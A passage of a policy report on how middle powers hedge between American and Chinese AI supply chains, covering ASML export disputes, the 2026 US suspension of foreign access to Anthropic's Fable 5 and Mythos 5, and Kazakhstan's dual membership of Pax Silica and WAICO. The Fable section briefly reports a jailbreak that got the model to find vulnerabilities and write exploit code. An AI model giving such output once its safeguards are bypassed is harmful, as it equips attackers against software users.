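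Dutch ministers have fought the bill since the spring. The trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, lobbied against it in Washington in June, the month the European Union joined Pax Silica, and told parliament on 26 November that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" (Quell, 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales to China*). His government prefers to decide case by case. *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML* (Ma, 2026), a Global Times article that cites Reuters, reports that the Dutch would ask Washington not to enforce the law if it passed, and would consider countermeasures with the EU. The foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, said while visiting Beijing that he opposed such extraterritorial measures (People's Daily Online, 2026, *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction*).

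The Dutch also have reason to fear China. In September 2025 the government issued an order letting it block decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned company in Nijmegen that makes simple chips for cars and electronics, because it feared that production and know-how would leave Europe. China responded by stopping exports from Nexperia's Chinese factory, and carmakers in several countries ran short of parts. The Dutch suspended the order in November. Although Nexperia's chips have little to do with AI, the dispute showed Dutch ministers the harm a confrontation with Beijing could do. ASML could also face legal trouble in China if it obeyed an American servicing ban.

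### Whether delay helped China stockpile

Supporters of the MATCH Act argue that allied governments left a gap in their export controls that China used. The Vandenberg Coalition's *MATCH Act Primer* (2026), which campaigns for the bill, points to the hundreds of Dutch immersion machines that China has imported. The dates fit this account, since the Dutch limits on newer immersion machines took effect eleven months after the American controls of October 2022, and ASML's existing licences let it deliver many of these machines until the end of 2023. According to IO+, the Chinese memory makers CXMT and YMTC have since stockpiled enough DUV machines for three years of expansion. CXMT is also developing its own HBM, so Dutch machines are helping China to replace South Korean memory.

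The rush to beat the controls was only part of the reason for the surge in sales. ASML said at the time that it was filling old Chinese orders, which had waited while customers elsewhere took most of its output. American toolmakers also sold heavily to China in the same years. The US House select committee on China found in October 2025 that Chinese customers had bought $38 billion of equipment in 2024 from the world's five largest toolmakers, three of which are American. A large part of China's stockpile was therefore legal under American rules and cannot be blamed on Dutch reluctance.

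The stockpile also leaves China dependent on ASML. Without Dutch maintenance, machines bought for three years of expansion would start to lose much of their value well before the three years were up, if IO+'s estimate of 12 to 18 months is right. China has no replacement ready. Huawei-linked SiCarrier is testing an immersion machine at SMIC, but Takshashila Institution's *ASML's Blowout Quarter Is a Geopolitical Signal* (2026) describes such tools as prototypes and notes that ASML needed thirteen years to turn a working EUV prototype into a product.

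So delay gave China time to buy machines, and those machines have let it make more AI chips than it otherwise could have. Nobody knows how many more, because there is no way to separate purchases made in fear of new controls from those Chinese companies would have made anyway. The MATCH Act may repeat the problem, because Chinese buyers have known about the proposed ban since April 2026 and the bill gives allies another 150 days after it becomes law.

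### Whether the suppliers restrained the superpowers

The case for hedging is that suppliers with customers on both sides make each superpower hold back. There is some evidence that the United States has done so. Washington has usually tightened its own controls first and given the Netherlands and Japan time to follow. When it ended the Korean companies' special status, it gave them annual licences rather than letting their factories in China run down. Dutch opposition may have slowed the MATCH Act, though many bills spend eight months in Congress without any foreign lobbying.

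That restraint has limits, as SK Hynix found in Dalian. It is vital to Nvidia as a supplier of HBM, but that did not win it a licence for NAND equipment there. It could hardly threaten to withhold HBM, because it would have lost its most profitable business.

Another argument for restraint is that a chokepoint weakens when a government uses it. Dassen says the MATCH Act would speed up Chinese development of competing machines (Zhang, 2026, *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive*). ASML has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but South Korea's experience supports it. In 2019 Japan restricted exports of chipmaking chemicals to South Korea, which responded by building up its own producers (Siyi Liu, 2026, *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*). Lithography machines are much harder to copy than chemicals, though, and China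 has had a reason to try since it lost access to EUV in 2019. A new ban might add money and urgency to that effort without changing its direction.

This evidence does not show that the suppliers' reluctance to take sides slowed AI development in either superpower. American companies have had all the Dutch machines and Korean memory the suppliers could make for them, and AI demand gave ASML record sales in the third quarter of 2026. Chinese developers have been short of advanced chips, partly because the suppliers complied with limits on EUV machines and HBM. The suppliers' reluctance mainly kept older machines and their maintenance available to China, which weakened the American effort to hold China back and let both sides keep building.

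### No known demands for AI safety

Neither government is known to have used its chokepoint to ask for AI safety measures. Dutch ministers have justified their export controls by citing the risk of military use, unwanted dependence on other countries and the need to protect Dutch technology. South Korea hosted an AI safety summit in Seoul in 2024, but did not make memory chip sales conditional on the promises companies made there. Export licences are mostly confidential, so either government could have made such a request privately, but a condition that other governments and companies didn't know about would do little to spread a norm.

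A safety condition would also be hard to enforce because these suppliers are several steps removed from AI developers. ASML sells to chipmakers such as TSMC, which make processors for designers such as Nvidia, which sell them to cloud companies and AI developers. The Dutch government could influence how a developer tests its models only if each of these companies passed the condition on to the next. South Korea is a step closer, since SK Hynix sells directly to Nvidia, but Nvidia doesn't decide when a developer may release a model.

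Both states would also risk American retaliation, because their companies rely on American technology and customers. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that middle powers should not use lithography or HBM as leverage, since the dependence is mutual and threats would invite a confrontation. That advice is about bargaining in general, but it also applies to safety. A state that threatened to withhold memory or lithography machines could lose the trust of both sides, which Tran's theory of brokerage requires.

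## When access to models was withheld in 2026

Users of the best American AI models cannot stock up before an expected ban, as buyers of physical goods from South Korea and the Netherlands can, because they never receive the model itself. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered the developer Anthropic to cut off all foreign users of its two newest models. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model. The order made no exception for allies. Although it lasted less than three weeks, it showed governments that rely on American models how quickly they could lose access.

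### The suspension of Fable and Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is very good at finding security flaws in software, but withheld it from the general public. By early June the members of this programme, Project Glasswing, had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and Anthropic was adding about 150 organisations, according to the company's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). The new members came from more than 15 countries, including India, Japan, South Korea, France and Germany, The Free Press Journal reported. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported that the EU's cybersecurity agency was also due to join.

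Foreign partners had already waited for access. Asterisk's *Beware the Permanent Periphery* notes that by late May a handful of American firms had a two-month head start with the most capable model, and it expects later models to reach other countries at least as late.

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small number of Glasswing partners. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable has much stronger safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Three days later, at 5:21 p.m. Washington time, Anthropic received the government's directive. It barred all foreign nationals from both models, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, according to its *Redeploying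 Fable 5* (2026), so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Its older models stayed available.

The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable's safeguards (a "jailbreak"). They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code that exploited one of them. Anthropic thought this too minor to justify recalling a product. It later found that many weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the exploit. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had an obvious interest in the result. But if the results are correct, the order withheld an ability that foreigners could already get from a Chinese supplier.

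While Fable was offline, OpenAI limited the release of its new model, GPT-5.6. It said that, at the government's request, it was starting with a small group of partners whose participation it had shared with officials. OpenAI described this as voluntary (Fortune, 2026). In early June, President Trump had signed an executive order under which developers could choose to give the government up to 30 days' early access to powerful models. But *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy et al., 2026) says the administration "appeared to strong-arm" the company.

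The government eased the restrictions in two steps. On 26 June it let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners" (Fortune, 2026). These were American organisations, although the permission also covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's (Tech Policy Press). On 30 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that "the controls in the June 12 letter are withdrawn" (Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, but Anthropic was still in talks with the government about when more of its international partners could use Mythos 5.

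Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases. It also promised to give American officials early access to its most capable models and their safeguards for testing, to tell them about significant jailbreaks, and to supply computing power for government research. Lutnick linked the end of the controls to Anthropic's agreement to detect and address security risks, according to DW.

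The episode therefore strengthened the safety norm of testing before release, but only between an American company and its own government. The UK's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch, but British users lost access along with everyone else, and Anthropic made its new promises to the US government.

### Whether answering a prompt is an export

The Commerce Department acted through an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice telling one company that it needs a licence. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the two provisions the letter cited. One is a regulation on military-intelligence uses in a limited set of countries, including China and Russia, which makes it an odd basis for cutting off civilian users in Canada. The other lets the government impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.

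More fundamentally, it is unclear whether Anthropic exported anything. American law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. But Fable's users send prompts and receive answers without ever seeing the model's weights. BIS has previously said that potential access to technology alone is not a release, and has treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules.

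The government could reply that access lets foreigners copy a model through distillation, which means asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. The essay finds this unconvincing because the rules on releases to foreigners already exempt compiled software, even though a determined engineer can reconstruct the source code from it. The department might have had a stronger case under the Diffusion Rule, which included a control on model weights, but the administration had abandoned the rule in 2025.

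A legal technology company sued on 23 June, and the government withdrew the controls a week later. The weakness of the legal case for the controls should give foreign users little reassurance, because the order took effect immediately and courts rarely settle a new question of export law in nineteen days.

The next order could also be easier to sustain. The June order hurt the United States because Americans lost access to Fable too. Greenberg Traurig now advises companies to work out which of their users are foreign nationals and which of their systems call the restricted models. If developers and their customers build such checks, Washington could cut off foreigners without cutting off Americans, and would have less reason to relent quickly.

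### What a state can keep

A chip already installed in a Malaysian data centre keeps working until it wears out, even if Washington blocks later shipments. A proprietary model, however, runs on computers controlled by its developer or a cloud company, so customers who lose access keep the outputs they already have but cannot generate new ones. The order came three days after Fable's release, but foreign users could not have stored the model even with more time.

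Distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs, is the closest thing to stockpiling AI in case access is withheld. Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories such as DeepSeek of distilling its models. But a distilled model is usually weaker than the original, and developers try to block the practice.

An open-weight model, by contrast, is a set of files. Humain's Arabic model, for example, has 428 billion parameters. At one byte each they take up 428 gigabytes, little enough for a portable hard drive. To run the model, a data centre has to hold all the parameters in its processors' memory, and an H100 has 80 gigabytes:

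428 ÷ 80 ≈ 5.4

The model would therefore need at least six H100s, and a standard server has eight. A ministry with one such server could keep using the model for years without anyone's permission, although a national service would need many more servers. For this reason, Chatham House considers foreign open models much safer for middle powers than foreign proprietary ones, but warns that some dependence remains. Middle powers would still rely on foreign developers to publish new versions.

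That depends partly on China, which on 16 October 2026 proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters, as AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*. The draft would cover deploying restricted models overseas, but not foreigners' use of Chinese models through websites, apps or APIs, the kind of access that the United States cut off in June. It also exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and offers simpler licensing for open-source exports. China's commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. Until a final list takes effect, exporters must register the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI*.

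A government that has already downloaded Qwen would lose nothing under this draft. Access to future models is less certain, because even a simplified licence lets officials delay or refuse it. Custom work may be more exposed. If Humain wanted the successor to its Arabic model to be built on an unpublished MiniMax model that was on the restricted list, MiniMax might need a Chinese licence to install it in Riyadh. Humain would then depend on American licences for its chips and a Chinese licence for its model.

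### What governments did afterwards

Several governments announced or expanded AI programmes in the months after the suspension, but most of the best-known programmes had begun earlier. The figures below come from Brookings.

| Programme | Scale | Under way before June 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Japan's Noetra, which is developing models for robots and industry | 44 investors and a planned cluster of about 27,500 Nvidia Rubin chips | Probably |
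| South Korea's Sovereign AI Foundation Model project | Public support for competing groups of Korean companies; four notable models in the first half of 2026 | Yes |
| EU "gigafactories", large AI data centres | Tender of 30 July 2026 for up to seven, with up to €10 billion of public money and at least €20 billion sought from investors | Yes, since February 2025 |

The European tender opened seven weeks after the American order, but the EU had announced the plan 17 months before the tender, so it was not a response to the order. The EU's original ambition was €20 billion for the gigafactories, and the public commitment has since shrunk. Even the full €30 billion, about $35 billion, would buy little more than a gigawatt of computing at the price of Stargate UAE, spread over as many as seven sites. Five American technology companies expect to spend more than $700 billion in 2026, much of it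 on AI infrastructure. The EU joined Pax Silica in late June, while Fable was still offline, so the suspension did not drive it away from Washington.

Japan's timing is harder to establish. Brookings described Noetra in early September, less than three months after the order, but the project already had 44 investors, a government selection process and a planned computing cluster, so work on it probably began before the order. Noetra would give Japan models that no American official could switch off, but they would run on American chips. Brookings suggests that middle powers jointly buy reserves of advanced chips and keep open-weight models ready in case they lose access to proprietary ones.

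South Korea's efforts have produced more results. According to figures from its science ministry, the country produced eight notable models in 2025, compared with 59 from the United States and 35 from China. Four more followed in early 2026, but they must have been largely finished before Anthropic received its letter.

The spread of Chinese open models is also difficult to attribute to the suspension. Even before June, ORF Middle East judged them good enough for most business tasks at a fraction of the American price, and advised middle powers to plan for leaving a supplier as well as choosing one. Munga (2026), in *China and the United States Are Running Different AI Races in Africa*, finds that African developers choose models for the practical reasons of affordability, access and agency. The suspension made continued access a stronger reason to choose open models, but their price was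 already a reason. Humain launched its MiniMax-based model twelve weeks after the order, which is consistent with a response, but it may have done so because it wanted a better Arabic model.

The episode gave supporters of national AI programmes a vivid example, which both Brookings and Carnegie used within months. There is much less evidence that it increased funding for those programmes.

### Four scenarios for hedging

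How much a state would suffer in a longer suspension depends on what it could use instead. The Carnegie essay builds four scenarios by varying the speed of progress at the frontier and the "frontier premium", its term for the gap between the best models and open-source or other cheap alternatives.

A simple calculation illustrates how the size of the gap and the pace of progress interact. Suppose a state loses the best model and falls back on an open one that is 80 percent as useful if the gap is small, or 40 percent if it is large. Suppose also that the usefulness of the best model doubles every 24 months when progress is slow and every 6 months when it is fast. If the state gets no new open models for a year, the value of its open model relative to the best one falls to 2^(−12/24), or 0.71, of its starting level when progress is slow, and to 2^(−12/6), or 0.25, when it is fast. The percentages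 are invented, but the pattern does not depend on the exact numbers.

| Scenario | Progress | Gap | Fallback's relative value at the cut-off | After a year without new versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt for Advantage | Slow | Small | 80% | 57% |
| Transform or Die | Fast | Small | 80% | 20% |
| Tiered Access | Slow | Large | 40% | 28% |
| Chokepoint World | Fast | Large | 40% | 10% |

Hedging works best in the Adopt for Advantage scenario. A state that has downloaded a Chinese model can lose access to its American one and still do most of its work a year later. This protection costs little, though states also have the least to fear from a cut-off there.

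In Transform or Die, cheap models keep up with the frontier, but any single copy soon becomes outdated. A hedging state is therefore safe only while somebody keeps releasing new models, so China's licensing rules would matter as much to it as America's. It would do better to have open models from several countries than to depend on Beijing instead of Washington.

If AI progress is slow and the gap between suppliers is large, a second supplier protects a state only partly. Its models are plainly worse, but the state has time to negotiate to regain access to the better ones. Hedging could also hurt the state in this case, because Washington might reserve the best access for countries with few Chinese ties, much as it required G42 to give up Chinese partners before it could get chips.

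Chokepoint World is the most dangerous scenario for middle powers. In Carnegie's description, one or a few companies have systems that nobody can easily copy, they have learned to block distillation, and American chip controls help widen the lead over China. Washington then has both the means and the motive to restrict access to the best American models, perhaps with exceptions for allied government agencies, and a downloaded Chinese model offers little protection. The essay advises middle powers to hold something the United States needs, such as a position in the chip supply chain, which it considers useful in almost every scenario and most useful in the worst ones. There is some reason to doubt this, because in June 2026 Dutch and South Korean users lost Fable along with everyone else, although American AI depends on ASML's machines and SK Hynix's memory. Those chokepoints may provide more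 leverage in a long dispute than they did in a sudden one.

A government may also face two of these scenarios at once, because the gap varies between tasks. Open models already suffice for much office work, while Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better than any other model at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* gives a reason to expect restrictions where the gap is widest. A great power can withhold its systems if AI's advantage is mainly military, but if the advantage is mainly economic, it has to spread them through its own economy, and ideally its allies', to benefit from its lead.

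A ministry that hedges with Qwen is therefore fairly well protected against losing its translation and drafting tools. Its cybersecurity agency, which may have to defend against attackers with Mythos-level abilities, has no comparable second supplier. Cooperating with other middle powers may help that agency more than hedging. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) draws the same lesson from earlier cyber crises.

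## Kazakhstan's membership of both the American and the Chinese AI blocs

Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica, the American initiative on AI supply chains, on 25 June 2026. Three weeks later it became a founding member of the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China leads. It was still the only state in both groups on 22 October, when the London think tank RUSI published *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives*. American officials have since insisted that their partners must choose. Kazakhstan is therefore the best available test of whether a state can belong to both blocs, which is a more visible kind of hedging than buying products from both.

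### Pax Silica

The United States and six partners signed the Pax Silica Declaration in Washington on 12 December 2025. *The Pax Silica Declaration by countries attending the Pax Silica Summit* (Australia's Department of Industry, 2025) describes it as an agreement to build secure and innovative technology supply chains together. According to ITIF (2026), a Washington think tank, the declaration covers critical minerals, energy, semiconductors, advanced manufacturing and AI infrastructure.

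The initiative's declaration is mostly about AI, although its name refers to silicon. Carnegie Endowment (2026) counted seven uses of "artificial intelligence" in the declaration and one of "semiconductors". It sees the initiative as the front end of the US effort to promote the American technology stack abroad.

| Date | New signatories | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 12 December 2025 | United States, Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, United Kingdom | 7 |
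| By mid-June 2026 | Finland, India, Norway, Philippines, Qatar, Sweden, UAE | 14 |
| Summit of 25–26 June 2026 | Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador, European Union, Germany, Greece, Kazakhstan, Netherlands, Panama | 24 |
| July 2026 | Italy | 25 |

Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) point out in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that the declaration is not binding. The State Department has put a little money into the initiative, inviting bids in July for three projects worth between $1 million and $50 million each. The first is a system for tracking shipments of chips and minerals, which will be tested at Panama's ports. In *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, Bean reports complaints that the group is unfocused, centred on the United States and missing obvious members such as Canada and Mexico, but still thinks it is better placed than similar groups.

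At the June summit, 35 governments also signed a separate text, the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership* (published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs), which contains no firm commitments. The signatories "support" policies that encourage innovation and investment, "plan" to cooperate on energy, minerals and chips, and will "explore" ways to export "our AI stack" together. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) describes this as a preference for pro-growth policies over strict regulation. The signatories want AI to be "secure and trusted", but they do not mention testing models for dangerous capabilities, reporting incidents or keeping humans in control.

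In mid-November 2026 ten members signed a further text, the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity (Open Magazine, *India Joins US-Led Declaration to Secure AI Supply Chains Amid China Competition*). The signatories agreed to treat protecting critical technology supply chains as a shared endeavour (Deccan Chronicle, *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains*, 2026). They want to stop the unauthorised transfer or misuse of sensitive technology (Combs, *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*, 2026). They planned five working groups but imposed no immediate trade restrictions (Radar Digital, *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security*, 2026).

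Kazakhstan did not sign, probably because it joined Pax Silica only in June and not as a punishment for joining WAICO. All ten signatories (the seven founders plus India, Qatar and the UAE) had belonged to Pax Silica before the June summit. None of the governments that joined in June signed, including Germany and the Netherlands, which have not joined WAICO.

### WAICO

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed WAICO in July 2025, and representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation meant to promote cooperation and global governance and help AI develop in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction".

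Kazakhstan's AI ministry published a draft of the agreement for public comment. Under the draft, according to Elgeldina's *Kazakhstan May Become Founding Member of New International AI Organization*, members would cooperate on governance, standards and safe development for civilian purposes only, which excludes military AI. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), published by the RCC, a communications body of former Soviet states, lists the organisation's main functions as harmonising technical standards, making AI systems work together and supporting open-source AI. Support for open source suits China, whose developers lead in open-weight models.

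The founding members included Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil, Venezuela and ten African countries, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization*. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) records eight more signatories on 30 and 31 July: Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam. They brought the total to 37, and by November China counted 38 founding members.

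WAICO is a more formal commitment than Pax Silica because its members have signed an international agreement that they must also ratify. China's legislature was the first to ratify it, as EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) reported on 10 November. China was then still preparing the organisation for full operation and inviting more countries to join. The Chinese and Kazakh summaries of the agreement mention no duty to buy Chinese technology or to stay out of other groups.

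The two blocs use similar words for different concerns. In the Pax Silica texts, "secure" and "trusted" mostly concern who supplies the technology and who might steal it. WAICO's founders name safe development as an aim, but the summaries include nothing as specific as a test or a duty to report incidents. So far, neither group has many safety norms that a state could carry to the other.

### How Kazakhstan joined both

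Zhaslan Madiyev, Kazakhstan's deputy prime minister and AI minister, signed both the Pax Silica Declaration and the AI Opportunity Statement in Washington. In *Kazakhstan Joins the Pax Silica Initiative* (2026), the Government of Kazakhstan stressed that it could contribute critical minerals, energy and a location between Europe and Asia. It hoped for investment, technology transfer and access to partners' markets in return. Oil makes up about half of Kazakhstan's exports, and the government wants to process the country's minerals at home instead of exporting them raw.

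The ministry accepted comments on the WAICO draft until 15 July, and Madiyev signed the agreement in Shanghai the next day. Elgeldina reports that the ministry expected no negative social, economic or legal consequences from joining.

On 17 July President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev addressed the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, beginning in Mandarin. He praised China's AI researchers and its share of the world's AI patents, and argued that no country should remain only a consumer of AI (President of Kazakhstan, *The Head of State addressed the World Artificial Intelligence Conference*, 2026). According to RUSI, he stood at Xi Jinping's right for the group photograph and spoke ahead of two prime ministers and the UN Secretary-General. RUSI notes that officials settle such arrangements in advance.

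The same minister signed Kazakhstan up to both blocs, and the president attended the launch of the Chinese one. Disagreement between ministries therefore doesn't explain the double membership, though it may explain Malaysia's short-lived Huawei announcement. Dana Masalimova, a former Kazakh diplomat, told the Associated Press that "we don't want this binary choice", but also that the country was in a "very precarious spot".

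### What Kazakhstan takes from each side

Kazakhstan's technology is much less evenly balanced than its diplomacy. Most of the suppliers in the table come from RUSI's account.

| Layer | Supplier | What Kazakhstan gets |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Nvidia (United States) | H200s for both national supercomputers; newer GB300 and Vera Rubin chips planned |
| Data centres | Firebird (United States) | A campus at Ekibastuz, under construction |
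| Data centres | SuperX (Singapore) | A proposal for a national computing centre of up to 1 gigawatt |
| Cloud | Google (United States) | An agreed node in Astana |
| Models | Meta (United States) | Published weights, on which Kazakh developers built KazLLM and Sherkala |
| Finance | Citi (United States) and Freedom Holding | A memorandum on a large AI cluster |
| Standards | ISO and IEC, two international bodies | Material for Kazakhstan's first national AI standards |

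The Government of Kazakhstan's *Kazakhstan Plans to Establish a World-Class Artificial Intelligence Cluster* reports the memorandum with Citi. Its *Kazakhstan has approved national standards for artificial intelligence* reports the seven standards, which cover areas including system architecture and risk management. At least one standard comes from ISO and IEC, so Kazakhstan can use it with both American and Chinese suppliers.

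China is missing from the table partly because its role is harder to trace. RUSI finds that China supplies pieces of several layers. Chinese companies also invest heavily in Kazakhstan, though not mainly in AI, and in July Xi and Tokayev met to expand cooperation under the Belt and Road Initiative. Kazakhstan hopes to gain a voice in regional and global standards through WAICO. Investment and a voice in standards are valuable, especially for a country that borders China, but they would not allow a data centre to keep growing without Nvidia's chips.

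The Gulf states rely on American chips but can use Chinese models instead of American ones. Kazakhstan's two flagship language models are also built on American weights. Because those weights are open, Kazakhstan can keep the existing versions, and its developers could build the next ones on Qwen or another Chinese model. Kazakhstan would have both options even if it had not joined WAICO.

### The data centres at Ekibastuz

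Kazakhstan's largest AI project is the "Data Center Valley" at Ekibastuz, a coal-mining and power-generating city in the north-east. In June 2026 the government signed agreements for it with Firebird, a Nvidia-backed American start-up. *Kazakhstan signs $10bn AI deal with Nvidia-backed Firebird* (Stan, 2026) reports that the first phase will cost about $5 billion, including $1 billion from the state-owned operator Kazakhtelecom. Most of the rest of the $10 billion headline figure was covered only by a memorandum and had not yet been committed.

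Madiyev says the site will run 100,000 AI chips. The Middle East Institute's rough figure for the Gulf, 500,000 chips per gigawatt, gives an idea of the electricity this would take:

100,000 ÷ 500,000 = 0.2 gigawatts, or 200 megawatts

That is close to the 186 megawatts that the minister plans to commission in 2027. Builders have started on a smaller first facility of 50 megawatts. In September, Satubaldina (2026) reported in *Kazakhstan Seeks Digital Leverage in AI Race* that they had nearly finished excavating for its energy centre and "AI factory", and that it should begin operating in June 2027. By the same ratio, the facility would hold about 25,000 chips. Officials eventually want a gigawatt, and project estimates put export revenue from the planned 100,000 chips at $3 billion a year or more.

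The Firebird agreements preceded Kazakhstan's entry into Pax Silica by about ten days and its entry into WAICO by a month, so they were not a concession to win the country back from the Chinese bloc. Kazakhstan's longstanding ties with China may still have made American officials more eager for the project to succeed, but there is no direct evidence of this.

### Washington's demand for a choice

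By mid-August American officials had drafted a response to Kazakhstan's double membership. Reuters saw the undated State Department letter, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US to warn partners they cannot join AI coalition*. It was addressed to all 35 signatories of the AI Opportunity Statement, including some outside Pax Silica. "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing," the officials wrote, arguing that a state could not combine Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". They did not name China, but an American official confirmed that countries that joined Beijing's framework would face exclusion.

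Reuters could not determine when the department meant to send the letter, or whether officials would change it first. The department refused to comment on "purportedly leaked internal documents", and Kazakhstan's embassy in Washington did not reply to Reuters. It is unclear whether any government received the letter.

In October, however, the State Department made a similar demand openly. It told the Associated Press that countries could not be trusted partners in Pax Silica while "substantively engaging" in initiatives with "a competing vision for super intelligence". This is looser than the draft, which ruled out membership itself. Kazakhstan could argue that it is not yet substantively engaging in an organisation that has barely begun to work. The vaguer wording also lets American officials decide when a partner has gone too far.

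China has made no matching demand. Its embassy in Washington responded to the draft letter by opposing the politicisation of trade and technology and warning that such actions would "stifle global AI advances". In October it argued that the two countries should use their respective strengths in AI instead of guarding against each other. This fits Kyle Chan's point that Beijing has to court third countries, whereas Washington already has a powerful network of allies. But when Reuters reported on the draft, Beijing was itself already considering restricting foreign access to some of its best models.

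No government is known to have changed course because of the American demand. RUSI counted 25 Pax Silica signatories in late October, the same number as in July and still including Kazakhstan. WAICO had 37 founding members by the end of July and 38 in November, so it gained at most one after Reuters described the letter. The threat may have discouraged other states from joining both groups, but recruitment would probably have slowed anyway, since governments had mostly signed up at or soon after the summer summits.

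### Indonesia on the outside

Indonesia's coordinating minister for economic affairs, Airlangga Hartarto, signed the WAICO agreement on the same day as Madiyev. Unlike Kazakhstan, Indonesia had not already joined Pax Silica, but it reportedly wants to belong to both. Washington can enforce its rule against Indonesia just by leaving an application unanswered, whereas enforcing it against Kazakhstan would mean expelling a member it had welcomed in June. American officials could therefore keep new states from joining both blocs even if they never act against Kazakhstan.

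Indonesia also has more chips at stake in the near future. The 170,000 Nvidia chips planned for Batam are several times as many as the first building at Ekibastuz could hold. But joining Pax Silica would not guarantee their delivery, since the American licence requirements of November cover Singapore, a founding member, as well as Indonesia.

### Whether the threat was credible

Exclusion from Pax Silica would by itself do Kazakhstan rather little harm. The declaration gives members no exemption from chip licensing, and the three projects open for funding are worth at most $150 million in total across all members. Losing the chips would be far worse, because Ekibastuz cannot operate without them. The Commerce Department controls the chip licences, and Kazakhstan has already had to wait for one before it could launch its first national supercomputer.

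The State Department's demand would therefore have been much stronger if Washington had made chip licences conditional on leaving WAICO. But the threat Reuters and the Associated Press described concerned membership of Pax Silica. Work at Ekibastuz continued. On 2 October, about seven weeks after Reuters reported on the draft, Kazakhtelecom, its subsidiary KT-Telecom and Firebird's Kazakh company signed an initial agreement to build a data centre.

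According to an unconfirmed report in November, the United States licensed the sale of 45,000 Nvidia chips to Kazakhstan. That would be nearly half the number planned for Ekibastuz. At 500 chips per megawatt, they would need about 90 megawatts, more than the first building will have. If the report is right, Washington approved a very large sale to a founding member of WAICO after telling its partners to choose between the two blocs, and was unwilling to withhold chips to enforce that choice.

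Even then, the pressure may have led Kazakhstan to give private assurances about how far it would work with WAICO, much as G42 gave assurances before Microsoft invested in it. The Commerce Department may also have had different priorities from the State Department. If the report is wrong, the only evidence is a preliminary agreement and a building site, and Washington can still refuse the chips.

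American officials also have reasons to avoid a break. In June they promoted Kazakhstan as the first Central Asian member of Pax Silica and as a source of critical minerals, in which China has near-monopolies. Expelling Kazakhstan would weaken the initiative's claim to offer an alternative to Chinese supplies. It would also waste American leverage, since Kazakhstan will need more licences for as long as Ekibastuz keeps growing.

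Kazakhstan can put off an open choice between the blocs. Only China had ratified the WAICO agreement by 10 November, so Kazakhstan can delay its own ratification and remain a founding member in name. If it ratifies and still receives the chips, Washington's demand for exclusivity will have failed in the one case where a state has openly defied it. A long delay would be harder to interpret, because it could be a concession to Washington or just the result of parliament moving slowly.

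## Singapore's work on AI safety with both sides

Singapore belongs only to Pax Silica, but it has twice persuaded researchers from American and Chinese institutions to agree on which AI safety problems most need work. Staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and Huawei contributed to the most recent agreement, in 2026. Kazakhstan, which belongs to both AI blocs, has no specific safety norm to pass from one to the other because neither bloc has adopted one yet.

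### Singapore's position between the blocs

Singapore signed the Pax Silica Declaration in December 2025 as one of its seven founders. Its representative, the senior civil servant Chng Kai Fong, spoke at the ceremony of harnessing AI "for the public good" (Singapore Law Watch, *Singapore signs US-led Pax Silica declaration on AI, global tech supply chain*). A month later, Singapore's digital ministry played down the commitment, telling parliament that the declaration was non-binding and that participants at the summit had discussed business opportunities in fields such as advanced manufacturing and AI infrastructure (MDDI, 2026).

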